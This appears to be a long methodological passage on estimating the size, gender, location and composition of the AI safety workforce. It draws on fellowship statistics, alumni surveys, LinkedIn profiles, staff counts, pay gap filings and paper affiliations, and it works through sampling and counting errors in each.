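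Apart from MATS, ARENA publishes the most useful figures. Women were 6 of 27 participants in its sixth round, 10 of 29 in its seventh, in January 2026, and 7 of 26 in its eighth that summer. ARENA described the rise from 22% in the sixth round to 34% in the seventh as significant, but with groups this small the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 36. Across all three rounds, 23 of 82 participants were women, or 28%, with a Wilson interval of about 19% to 39%. That is similar to MATS's figures for applicants, but ARENA doesn't publish the gender of its own applicants, so there is no way to tell whether its selection raised or lowered the share.

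Even if it did, the comparison would be inexact, because four of the 29 participants in the seventh round had applied in an earlier one and had been unable to come until then. ARENA also advertises mainly through narrow channels such as the 80,000 Hours job board, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. Its participants are therefore probably closer to the existing community than newcomers in general are.

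ARENA's reports count participants at each level of education. They list the places participants came from, such as the UK, the EU, India and Argentina, but give no numbers for each, so a country may be listed because of a single participant.

BlueDot's review of its March 2024 course has some data on country but none on gender. Jones reports that 94% of "strong" participants came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81% of other participants. Participants counted as strong if they had a very good application, a high-quality final project or a recommendation from a course leader. If strong participants are more likely to find work in the field, its geographic range will narrow again after admission, even though BlueDot did not use country to choose participants. Both percentages exclude people whose country is unknown and applicants whom BlueDot rejected.

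The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is larger than ARENA. More than 160 people took part in its spring 2025 round, according to SPAR, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April, and its first round runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it is early to expect cohort figures. The table also includes AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs in London, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A dash means no figures seem to be public.

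| Programme | Gender | Country | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Applicants since winter 2023–24; scholars and mentors for that winter | – | Applicants for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0; scholars for winter 2023–24 |
| ARENA | Participants, but not applicants | List of places without numbers | Participants |
| BlueDot | – | Share from richer countries, for one course | Partial results by career stage, for one course |
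| SPAR | – | – | – |
| Pivotal | – | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | – | – | – |
| LASR Labs | – | – | – |
| ERA | – | – | – |
| GovAI | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's fellowship | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's fellowship | – | – | – |

The gender figures therefore come from two programmes that mostly require people to spend weeks in Berkeley or London. SPAR is part-time and remote, which makes it easier to join for people who have jobs or can't get a visa, and its participants may well live in a wider range of countries. GovAI specialises in governance, which attracted relatively more women at MATS. Figures from SPAR and GovAI would be the most likely to change the apparent gender balance. Both could supply them with little effort, since a four-column table would be enough to show how many men, women, non-binary people and people who left the question blank were present at each selection stage.

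## Following programme alumni through surveys and online profiles

Programme statistics describe people on their way into the field. Finding out who stays means tracing participants months or years later, by survey or through their online profiles. Both methods have put the share of former fellows working in AI safety at about 80%, and both tend to miss people who have left the field.

### Two MATS alumni surveys

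In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It asked about their education, current work, job applications and publications. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if their goals are harmful), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, these two groups make up the 78% that MATS reports. Someone working on AI policy might not have fitted either category, although most definitions of AI safety would include them.

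A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 respondents. It covered employers, funding, publications and how MATS had helped respondents' careers. MATS warns that the survey was opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The analysis includes only the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later, so it leaves out the earliest alumni, who have had the most time to leave the field.

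The published results of the 2025 survey contradict each other. The table's percentages for each cohort imply that 101 of the 106 respondents (95%) worked at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary gives the share as "50–80%+". The table also implies that 86 respondents (81%) worked at a "frontier lab", a company that builds the most capable models. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could belong in both columns, but 81% is hard to believe because MATS, in an announcement for its winter 2025–26 round, placed just over 200 of its more than 450 alumni at a list of employers that includes non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as the big AI companies. An error in how MATS processed the employer answers could explain the high figures in both columns.

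The figure is still 95% (69 of 73) without the fellows from the summer 2025 round, so recent fellows don't explain it. They made up about a third of the 106, and had barely finished or were starting an extension.

Neither set of published results gives respondents' gender, age or country, so the surveys can't show whether women leave the field more often than men.

### If the people who left don't answer

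MATS does not report how many alumni it invited to take the 2025 survey. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with MATS's co-director, gives a total of 446 alumni. The response rate was 28% if MATS invited all of them, and higher if it invited fewer.

The share of all alumni still in the field depends on the response rate r, the share p among respondents and the share q among everyone else:

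share still in the field = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Nobody knows q, but different values are easy to try. The table uses 78% for respondents in 2024 and the doubtful 95% for respondents in 2025.

| Share of non-respondents still in the field | All alumni, 2024 survey (46% response) | All alumni, 2025 survey (28% response) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 70% |
| 40% | 57% | 55% |
| 20% | 47% | 41% |

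Using 80% instead of 95% for the 2025 respondents would lower each figure in the last column by only about 4 percentage points. Because so few people replied, the assumption about those who didn't affects the figures more than the replies do.

According to a correction to the 2024 report, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two of them first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including these two would have raised the capabilities share from 1.4% to 4.1%, but MATS rightly left them out because several other alumni had also replied late, and adding only these two would have been misleading. Late replies like these would be expected if people who had moved away from safety were slower to answer, but two people are far too few to establish a pattern.

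MATS also told a commenter in 2024 that it was separately researching where every alumnus worked, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. It later announced that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. MATS gives no method for this figure, which may come from that research. If 80% also applied to the roughly 157 alumni covered by the 2024 survey, about 82% of the non-respondents would have been in the field, and nonresponse would have made almost no difference to the survey's result. The comparison is loose because the later figure covers more cohorts and explicitly includes security work.

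### Finding alumni on LinkedIn

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* instead uses 647 public LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes that could lead directly to a job. The programmes are MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, the policy programmes IAPS and Talos Network, the journalism fellowship Tarbell, Apart Labs, and PIBBS, which is aimed at people with PhDs.

The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that it covers between a third and a half of all alumni, which implies a total of roughly 1,300 to 1,900. It has profiles for 218 of the 446 MATS alumni, or 49%.

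A commenter suggested two reasons why the other MATS alumni might be missing. Some may have left AI for jobs where listing MATS would mean little to an employer. In that case, the profiles would overstate the share of alumni who stay in the field. Others may be senior enough in AI safety to have removed MATS from their profiles, for instance to avoid messages from strangers, which would lead to an underestimate. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely.

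Clay's preliminary result was that about 80% of the alumni in the dataset still worked in AI safety. If only half of those missing did, the true share would be about 60% if the profiles cover a third of alumni, or 65% if they cover half.

Clay found it encouraging that the average fellowship's figure matched MATS's own 80%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because MATS supplied a third of the profiles and people who have left the field are probably harder to find with either method.

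For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact started with its own records of the 342 people to whom it had offered places on a course, and searched for each one's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts. This kept people who never mention the course online in the denominator. BlueDot also estimated from the application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. Without this baseline, a high share of alumni in the field could partly reflect a programme's selection of people who already worked there.

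However, looking people up from a list can introduce the opposite error. A researcher who does safety work but has no public record of it can be mistaken for someone who has left the field.

### Deciding who still works in AI safety

Survey respondents classify their own work, but someone reading an online profile has to judge whether the person works in AI safety, and a title like "Research engineer, Google DeepMind" doesn't show whether they do. Clay used AI tools to extract data from the profiles, then judged subjectively whether each person worked in AI safety. Clay produced the results very quickly and describes them as "directional".

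The share of alumni counted as working in AI safety can depend heavily on how part-time work is treated. About five months after the extension phase of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS followed up 18 of the 36 participants. Of these 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety work and 17% did not yet have a job. The share working in AI safety is therefore 61% if only full-time work counts, or 83% if any safety work does.

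The usual way to test this kind of judgment is to have two people classify the same profiles without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement can be flattering. If each reader labels 80% of profiles as AI safety, they will agree on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who agreed on 84 profiles out of 100 would have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Clay reports no such check. A random sample of 100 profiles and a written definition would be enough for a first attempt, and the profiles the readers disagreed on would show where the definition needed work.

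The same sample could help with a larger search, in which a text classifier like the one Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita used on job advertisements would sort LinkedIn profiles that mention no fellowship. The classifier would need enough text, and many profiles give only an employer and a job title. Its errors could also distort the composition of the results. For example, policy staff might describe their work in more varied terms than engineers do, and a classifier that missed more of them would make the field look more technical than it is.

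### Why cohort sizes can't be added up

The profiles are more useful for measuring how often people attend more than one programme. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The "before" and "after" columns show when they did it relative to the fellowship in the first column.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 | 15 |
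| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20.3%) | 15 | 12 |
| ERA | 84 | 25 (29.8%) | 8 | 17 |
| Pivotal | 67 | 17 (25.4%) | 8 | 10 |
| Talos Network | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 11 | 12 |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11 (21.2%) | 6 | 9 |
| PIBBS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 | 3 |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 1 | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 4 | 0 |
| **All people** | **647** | **139 (21.5%)** | **80** | **72** |

The nine rows add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the total, presumably because some people attended two programmes and appear in two rows but only once in the total.

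Of the 647 people in the dataset, 80 had done an earlier fellowship and 72 had done a later one, which makes at least 152 additional places. Adding up the participant lists of all the programmes involved would therefore give at least 799 places, 23% more than the number of people. At that rate, 1,000 fellowship places would represent about 810 people.

The real excess is probably larger. Clay expects fellows to be much less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn than competitive ones. Some people also repeat the same programme. A commenter on Clay's post found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

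The amount of double counting depends on which programmes someone adds together. On the technical side, Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. On the governance side, the strongest links were between GovAI and three other programmes, ERA (13), IAPS (9) and Talos Network (7). A combined total for GovAI and IAPS would count many people twice, while adding Tarbell to almost any other programme would cause little double counting. The nine moves between GovAI and IAPS seem inconsistent with the table, which shows only four people at IAPS with another fellowship. Clay may have listed most people under only one of their programmes.

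Because cohorts overlap, adding them together also gives extra weight to people who attend several fellowships. ERA fellows were twice as likely to have done a fellowship afterwards as before, so the total would count many of them again at their next programme. If people who attend several fellowships differ in gender, age or country from those who find a job after one, the combined figures will overrepresent the first group.

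### What a profile can show

A well-kept LinkedIn profile gives a person's employer, city, degrees and previous jobs, with dates. Researchers can use these to count how many alumni live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, how many have a doctorate, and how many came from software engineering or government. They can also track changes over time, such as whether people who first joined a non-profit later went to an AI company. An anonymous survey would have to include questions on each of these facts, and researchers would have to find the same people again to measure change.

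Clay has not published breakdowns of this kind but lists several as possible projects, including the share of alumni still in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship, and how academic background affects people's paths through the programmes. The yearly shares would clearly improve on a single figure of 80%, which mixes current fellows with people who finished years ago.

Profiles are a poor source for most other traits. Anyone compiling data from them has to guess gender and ethnicity, usually from names and photographs. A graduation date gives a rough age for someone who went to university at 18, but the estimate could be 15 years out for someone who went later.

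Online profiles are also an unreliable guide to nationality. MATS reports that about half of its scholars are international, but many would correctly list their location as Berkeley or London during the programme. A first degree from Delhi suggests that a person grew up in India but doesn't show their nationality, and a first degree from Oxford suggests much less because Oxford draws students from all over the world.

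### Privacy

Clay shares the raw data only on request and approves each person individually, because the dataset contains personal information. Anyone outside the major AI safety organisations has to explain what they want it for. The restriction is reasonable, but it means few outsiders can check the 80% figure or correct a mistake in it.

Removing the names would not make the data anonymous. A person's fellowship, year, degree, city and employer will often identify them, particularly at a programme like IAPS, which has 12 profiles. A reader could find that person on LinkedIn in a few minutes and then learn anything else the dataset recorded about them, including a guess at their ethnicity or a judgment that they had left AI safety. The person may never have known that they were in the dataset, whereas someone asked to fill in a survey can refuse.

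Published totals are much less likely to identify individuals if the compiler merges small groups. The compiler could then publish tables of employer type, region and highest degree for nine fellowships, though a table for a small programme could not safely combine all three.

Without guessing anyone's gender, MATS could report how many men, women and non-binary people from each cohort were still in the field. Many people stated their gender when they applied, and MATS has been looking up where its alumni work, so it could link the two sets of records internally. It could also report how many alumni had no recorded gender or could not be found. It would need to make sure that the terms under which applicants gave their details allowed this use.

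## Counting staff from team pages and field maps

Fellowship records miss anyone who came into AI safety without a fellowship. To count staff instead, someone lists the organisations that do the work, estimates how many people each one has, and adds up the estimates. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 figure of 1,100 full-time equivalents from a count of this kind. Such counts can show how the field divides between technical and non-technical work, or between companies and universities.

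### McAleese's 2025 count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists technical and non-technical organisations separately, with a founding year, a category and an FTE estimate for each. McAleese based each estimate on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, its output and the people associated with it, and describes the resulting number as "an intuitive guess". The technical estimates range from 1 FTE for a researcher working alone to 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute.

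He estimated about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. By these figures, the field nearly tripled in three years, and the technical share fell from 75% to 55%.

Some of that shift is real, since bodies founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the non-technical FTE, including 50 at the European AI Office. The other 294 are at bodies that already existed in 2022, and are nearly three times his estimate for that year. Some of those bodies will have hired heavily since. A wider definition may explain much of the rest, because the 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, whose staff study many effects of AI besides catastrophe.

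McAleese also cites, as evidence of growth, the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", which rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300. Academics choose their own tags, though, so some may have put a newly popular label on work they were already doing.

### Checking the totals

The totals in McAleese's text don't all match the ones printed under his tables, or the sums of the rows.

| | In the text | Printed under the table | Sum of the rows |
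|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Technical FTE | 629 | 645 | 629 |
| Non-technical organisations | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| Non-technical FTE | 500 | 489 | 489 |

The two technical totals probably differ because the printed one was not updated after a correction. A commenter noticed that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the remaining row has 30. The correction does not explain the difference exactly, since it lowered the sum by 20 and the totals differ by 16.

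None of this changes the estimated size of the field much. Three of the technical organisations, with 25 FTE between them, closed in 2024. Leaving them out gives 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTE. The total of 1,093 is within 1% of the published 1,100.

Six organisations appear in both lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, the forecasting group Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese may not have counted anyone twice, because an organisation can have both engineers and policy staff. He treats MIRI's technical work as ending in 2024 and its advocacy as starting that year. The other five have 70 FTE in the non-technical list. Even if he had already counted all of these as technical staff, removing the duplicates would lower the total by only 6%.

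The company estimates are a bigger weakness. McAleese estimated 40 technical FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind numbers were. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and output, had counted only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and might have set the numbers too low. He acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work.

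The next table shows what happens if the true numbers at these three companies were twice his guesses.

| | As estimated | Three companies doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTE at the three companies | 85 | 170 |
| All technical FTE | 604 | 689 |
| All FTE | 1,093 | 1,178 |
| The three companies' share of technical FTE | 14% | 25% |

The total rises by 8%, but the companies' share of technical staff rises from one in seven to one in four. A small error in the total can therefore badly distort the estimated composition of the field.

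### Projecting today's staff into the past

McAleese fitted curves to his data and found that technical FTE had grown by 21% a year since 2010, and non-technical FTE by about 30%. He needed staff counts for every year but had only the latest ones, so he assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. As a result, Google DeepMind has 30 FTE in his data for 2010, the year it was founded, which is three fifths of the technical total for that year.

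A commenter who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his number was too high and suggested it might be more realistic to start each organisation at 1 FTE and increase it steadily to its present size, as his 2022 estimate had done. The table applies both this rule and the chart's rule to his 2025 list of technical organisations.

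| Year | Current size in every year | Steady growth from 1 FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

Between 2015 and 2025, technical FTE grew by 27% a year under the first rule and 37% under the second. The steady-growth rule fits the commenter's memory of 2015, but it gives only 158 FTE for 2022, about half the 300 McAleese estimated at the time. He had warned that the rule would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

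Comparing estimates made in different years is safer. The estimate of technical FTE rose from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, or 26% a year, though part of that growth may come from a more complete list. McAleese's 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about a fifth below what he found. A more complete list would have produced such a gap even if the field had grown exactly as he predicted.

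Closed organisations cause an error in the opposite direction. Someone searching the web in 2025 is less likely to find a group that closed in 2018 than one that is still hiring. Leaving such groups out makes the early field look too small and its growth too fast.

### The argument for a large undercount

Another commenter pointed out that McAleese's 2022 data had shown fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, his 2025 list would also be missing many people, and past revisions implied that he was undercounting by 50% to 100%. Technical FTE would then be between about 900 and 1,200.

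McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revisions. He had added organisations, and he had switched from the steady-growth rule to the current-size rule, which raises the numbers for earlier years. The switch alone could explain the change for 2016. His 2025 list gives 108 FTE for that year under the current-size rule but 34 under the steady-growth rule, which is no higher than his earlier figure. The commenter's example is therefore poor evidence of an undercount.

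The list could still have a large undercount for other reasons. It includes about 130 technical FTE from university groups and individual academics, a little over a fifth of the active total. The conference data showed that many academics who publish safety papers have no link to the organised community, so a compiler who starts from known safety organisations will tend to miss them.

### Field maps and how they age

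Directories of the field, often drawn as maps, can help find missing organisations. The best known is on AISafety.com. According to *Map of AI Safety v2*, the current version sorts entries into 16 categories, including empirical research, governance, funding, newsletters and podcasts. It also has a "graveyard" for projects that have ended.

The inclusion rules in *AI Safety World* require that an entry aim to reduce existential risk from AI, have produced at least one output towards that goal, and still be active. New projects from teams with a good record can be included before they have produced anything. The map generally groups individuals with their organisation or research agenda, and the maintainers had not settled when a person should have a separate entry.

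These rules suit a newcomer looking for somewhere to work or donate, but they make the map a poor basis for a headcount. A podcast and a company with a large safety team may each get one entry. The map also has a category for capabilities research, so counting its entries would not give the number of safety organisations. Anyone counting staff would have to choose the relevant entries and then estimate the staff at each one, as McAleese did.

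The maintainers depend heavily on readers to report changes. Robertson, who helps run AISafety.com, found a forum post listing upcoming events and added those missing from the site. This works well for projects that English-speaking forum users discuss but poorly for laboratories they haven't heard of. Closures are also harder to catch than openings, because founders want people to find their new organisation, while the former staff of a closed one have little reason to fill in a feedback form.

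Upkeep also costs money. A charity called Nonlinear paid for the first map through a bounty, and *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* says the map's creator knew of no plans for future funding. The map survived, but similar resources may not. Robertson reports that the AISafety.com team still maintains the AI safety part of an older database of effective altruism projects, but that nobody seems to maintain the rest. Nonlinear also funded a separate map of governance organisations, and *Interactive AI Governance Map* invites readers to correct it through a spreadsheet.

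*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field by research agenda instead of employer. Its compilers went through a year of papers and posts but spent only about two hours on each entry. Each entry estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on the agenda and lists "some names". These names are not a staff list, since those under *Pragmatic interpretability* include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Researchers can work on several agendas, so adding up the FTE estimates could count the same work more than once.

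### Company safety teams in 2026

McAleese was least sure of his numbers for the companies' safety teams, which drew more attention in 2026. That March, Olson (2026) suggested in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Mentat's online digest *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for the other two companies.

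McAleese listed 105 FTE at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, including policy staff, and had no entry for xAI. Replacing his 105 with 373 would raise the total for the field from 1,093 to 1,361 and the companies' share from 10% to 27%. The largest difference is at OpenAI, where he listed 25 FTE.

Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap at OpenAI, so the two counts probably include different jobs. Mentat points out that the 373 figure was given without a definition of a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (which deals with misuse of products) are different kinds of work. Olson also calls the staffing figures a rough estimate. The 373 figure therefore suggests that McAleese's company numbers could be much too low, but it is too uncertain to replace them.

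The 3.4% is even less stable, because it depends on how many other people the companies employ. Evans (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff throughout, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

Teams also shrink and merge. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A count from early 2024 would have been badly out of date by the autumn. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026. After such a merger, a count that relies on team names could miss researchers who are still doing the same work.

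Job advertisements are also public evidence of what companies are doing, but they are a poor substitute for a staff list. Epoch AI notes that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or brand new.

### What employers disclose about gender

British law requires employers with 250 or more employees to publish figures on their gender pay gap. These come from payroll records, so they avoid the nonresponse bias of surveys. Each filing also ranks staff by hourly pay, divides them into four equal groups and gives the percentage of women in each. An employer's share of women can be calculated from these percentages but not from the pay gap, since a company with 5% women could pay them the same on average as its men. In the Gender pay gap service's entry for *Digital Catapult*, a British technology innovation centre, women make up 25.0%, 38.5%, 52.3% and 55.4% of the four groups. Because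 the groups are the same size, the average of these figures, 42.8%, is the share of women among the men and women the filing covers.

The same calculation is not possible for Google DeepMind's safety staff. The Gender pay gap service's *Download gender pay gap data* files list private employers under their registered names, and DeepMind's British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other companies in the Alphabet group directly employ its workforce, so it would have no employees of its own to report on.

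Google still publishes a British pay gap report, the *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26*, which covers about 7,700 employees and gives a mean gap of 9%, down from 13% in the 2023/24 edition. The report attributes the gap to a shortage of women in senior leadership and technical roles. It has no separate figures for DeepMind or for any safety team, and it does not specify whether the 7,700 include DeepMind's researchers. If they do, and 60 of them work on safety, raising the share of women among those 60 from 10% to 40% would raise the share of women across Google UK by about a quarter of a percentage point.

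The AI Security Institute has a similar problem because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Women were 51.8% of the core department's staff in March 2025, according to DSIT's *Gender pay gap report, 2025*. That share is far above any estimate for AI safety researchers, but it covers civil servants in every kind of job. The department's official filing also covers four agencies, including the Met Office, Britain's weather service.

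The 250-employee threshold excludes most of the remaining field. No organisation on McAleese's lists has more than 75 FTE in AI safety, and most have fewer than 20. The large American companies could publish diversity reports voluntarily, but voluntary reports are less dependable than legally required ones. Google published one every year but seems to have stopped after 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish one.

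### Location by headquarters

McAleese's tables don't give locations, but anyone can look up each organisation's headquarters and assign all its staff there. The table here uses this method for five of his technical entries, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

| Organisation | Technical FTE | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 50 | London |
| Anthropic | 40 | San Francisco |
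| METR | 31 | Berkeley |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | London |
| OpenAI | 15 | San Francisco |

The two London organisations have 80 of the 166 FTE, so this method puts 48% of the staff in the UK and 52% in the US. Doubling the three company estimates would lower the UK share to 44%.

Companies with several offices cause a larger error. If half of DeepMind's 30 safety staff worked in California, the British share would be 39% instead of 48%. If 10 of Anthropic's 40 also worked in London, the share would rise to 45%, and the two errors would nearly cancel out, but only by luck. If everyone at METR and the AI Security Institute works in their organization's home country, and nothing is known about where the company staff work, the British share could be anything from 30% (50 of 166) to 81% (135 of 166).

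Remote staff skew location counts in a more predictable way. If a non-profit has a registered address in San Francisco and 20 employees, 12 of whom work from home in Germany, India and Brazil, a headquarters count places all 20 in San Francisco. Across many such organisations, this method exaggerates how concentrated the field is in a few cities, and a country with many remote researchers but no headquarters appears to have no researchers.

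A count by location depends on which organisations are listed as much as on their addresses. McAleese's technical list has one group in mainland China, at Peking University, with 10 FTE. Counting by headquarters would put under 2% of active technical staff in mainland China, although Concordia AI had named 11 key Chinese research groups the year before. Most of those groups are not on the list, so more accurate addresses would not correct the figure.

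For the organisations on a field map, a compiler could use team pages and public profiles to record where each person works, and report how many people had no known location. This would take much longer than looking up about 100 addresses, and someone would have to repeat it whenever people moved.

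## Author affiliations on research papers

A count by headquarters places everyone at their organisation's address. Research papers can be more precise, because most list an institution for each author. They also cover academics who appear on no safety organisation's team page. Turning papers into figures about people takes six steps: choosing a collection, deciding which papers are about safety, extracting the affiliations, distinguishing authors who share a name, assigning institutions to countries, and counting.

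### From papers to people

The smallest collections cover a few conferences. Their advantage is that the total number of papers is known, since organisers list every paper they accept. Roytburg and Miller used twelve conferences but had no papers from the 2025 rounds of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest, because the official records did not include them yet. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racial harm, used 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including papers from those two rounds.

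The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, merges five sources into a far larger collection, described in its *Documentation*. The collection holds more than 280 million articles on every subject, including journal articles and preprints, but it inherits the gaps in its sources and misses many Chinese journals. Such gaps can be large. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, which would have put Anthropic's share of safety research at zero if they had not collected the papers from the company's website.

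The next step is to pick out the safety papers, but 69,290 abstracts are too many to read by hand. Keyword searches are quick but imprecise, since a word like "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. Recent projects therefore give each title and abstract to a language model, along with a written definition of safety.

Affiliations come either from a database or from the papers themselves. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) took them from the PDFs of 20,549 conference papers. COMET (2026), an open dataset, does the same for about 2.8 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. Of its 12.1 million author-affiliation pairs, 75.8% match an entry in a public registry of research organisations. The unmatched quarter probably includes many organisations too new or too small for the registry, along with authors who wrote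 "Independent", both of which are common in AI safety.

Programs that identify authors by name can merge several people into one or split one person into two. If three people called Wei Zhang write one safety paper each, a program that doesn't distinguish them will count one author with three papers. That author would pass Roytburg and Miller's two-paper test, although none of the three people would. A program may also count someone twice if she changes her surname. Merging probably affects Chinese authors most, because many of them share a few surnames and writing their names in the Latin alphabet removes the characters that distinguish their given names. The count of people in China can therefore be too low even if the count of papers is right.

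The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns countries using the registry's entry for an institution where there is one, and its own model otherwise. It has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its data. A company with laboratories on two continents may also have a single entry, which would put all its authors in one country. Affiliations are recorded for each article, so a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts towards the United States for her earlier papers and the United Kingdom for her later ones. This is sensible for tracking research output, but a count of where researchers live now is better based only on each person's latest paper.

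### Full and fractional counting

Suppose a paper has three authors. The first works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the other two at the University of California, Berkeley. The counting rule determines how much credit China and the United States each get for the paper.

| Rule | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting: 1 for every country with an author | 1 | 1 | 2 |
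| Fractional counting: each author gets an equal share | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Under full counting, countries' shares can add up to more than 100%, because an international paper counts once for each country. Fractional counting avoids this, but neither method counts people. Under fractional counting, someone who writes ten papers alone counts as ten, and someone whose only paper has 30 authors counts as a thirtieth. Only the last row measures the composition of a workforce, and it depends on matching author names to the right people.

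The choice of counting rule can change which country ranks higher. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) lists 79 papers with at least one author in the United Kingdom and 60 with at least one in China. But China leads when papers are counted by first author, 51 to 47, and it has more distinct authors, 241 to 183.

Fractional counting can also change the balance between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues collected safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. They found 795 academic and 383 corporate papers, which gave companies 33% of the total. Fractional counting reduced these numbers to 438 and 255 and raised the companies' share to 37%. Neither percentage is industry's share of the whole field, since the project left out every other university.

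Counting authors by institution requires a rule for those with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one of the eleven institutions the project was studying if the author listed any of them, and otherwise to the first institution listed. A researcher who listed the University of Toronto first and Google DeepMind second would therefore count as Google DeepMind, so the rule favours the institutions being studied.

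*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks a paper in its reference list as industry work if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. A university paper with one company author out of three is not marked, although it would add one to the company's total under full counting and a third under fractional counting.

### Safety papers at three machine learning conferences

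The conference tracker mentioned earlier, which covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, shows growth most clearly. Its 2,328 safety papers make up 4.2% of the 55,794 papers accepted.

| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
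| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

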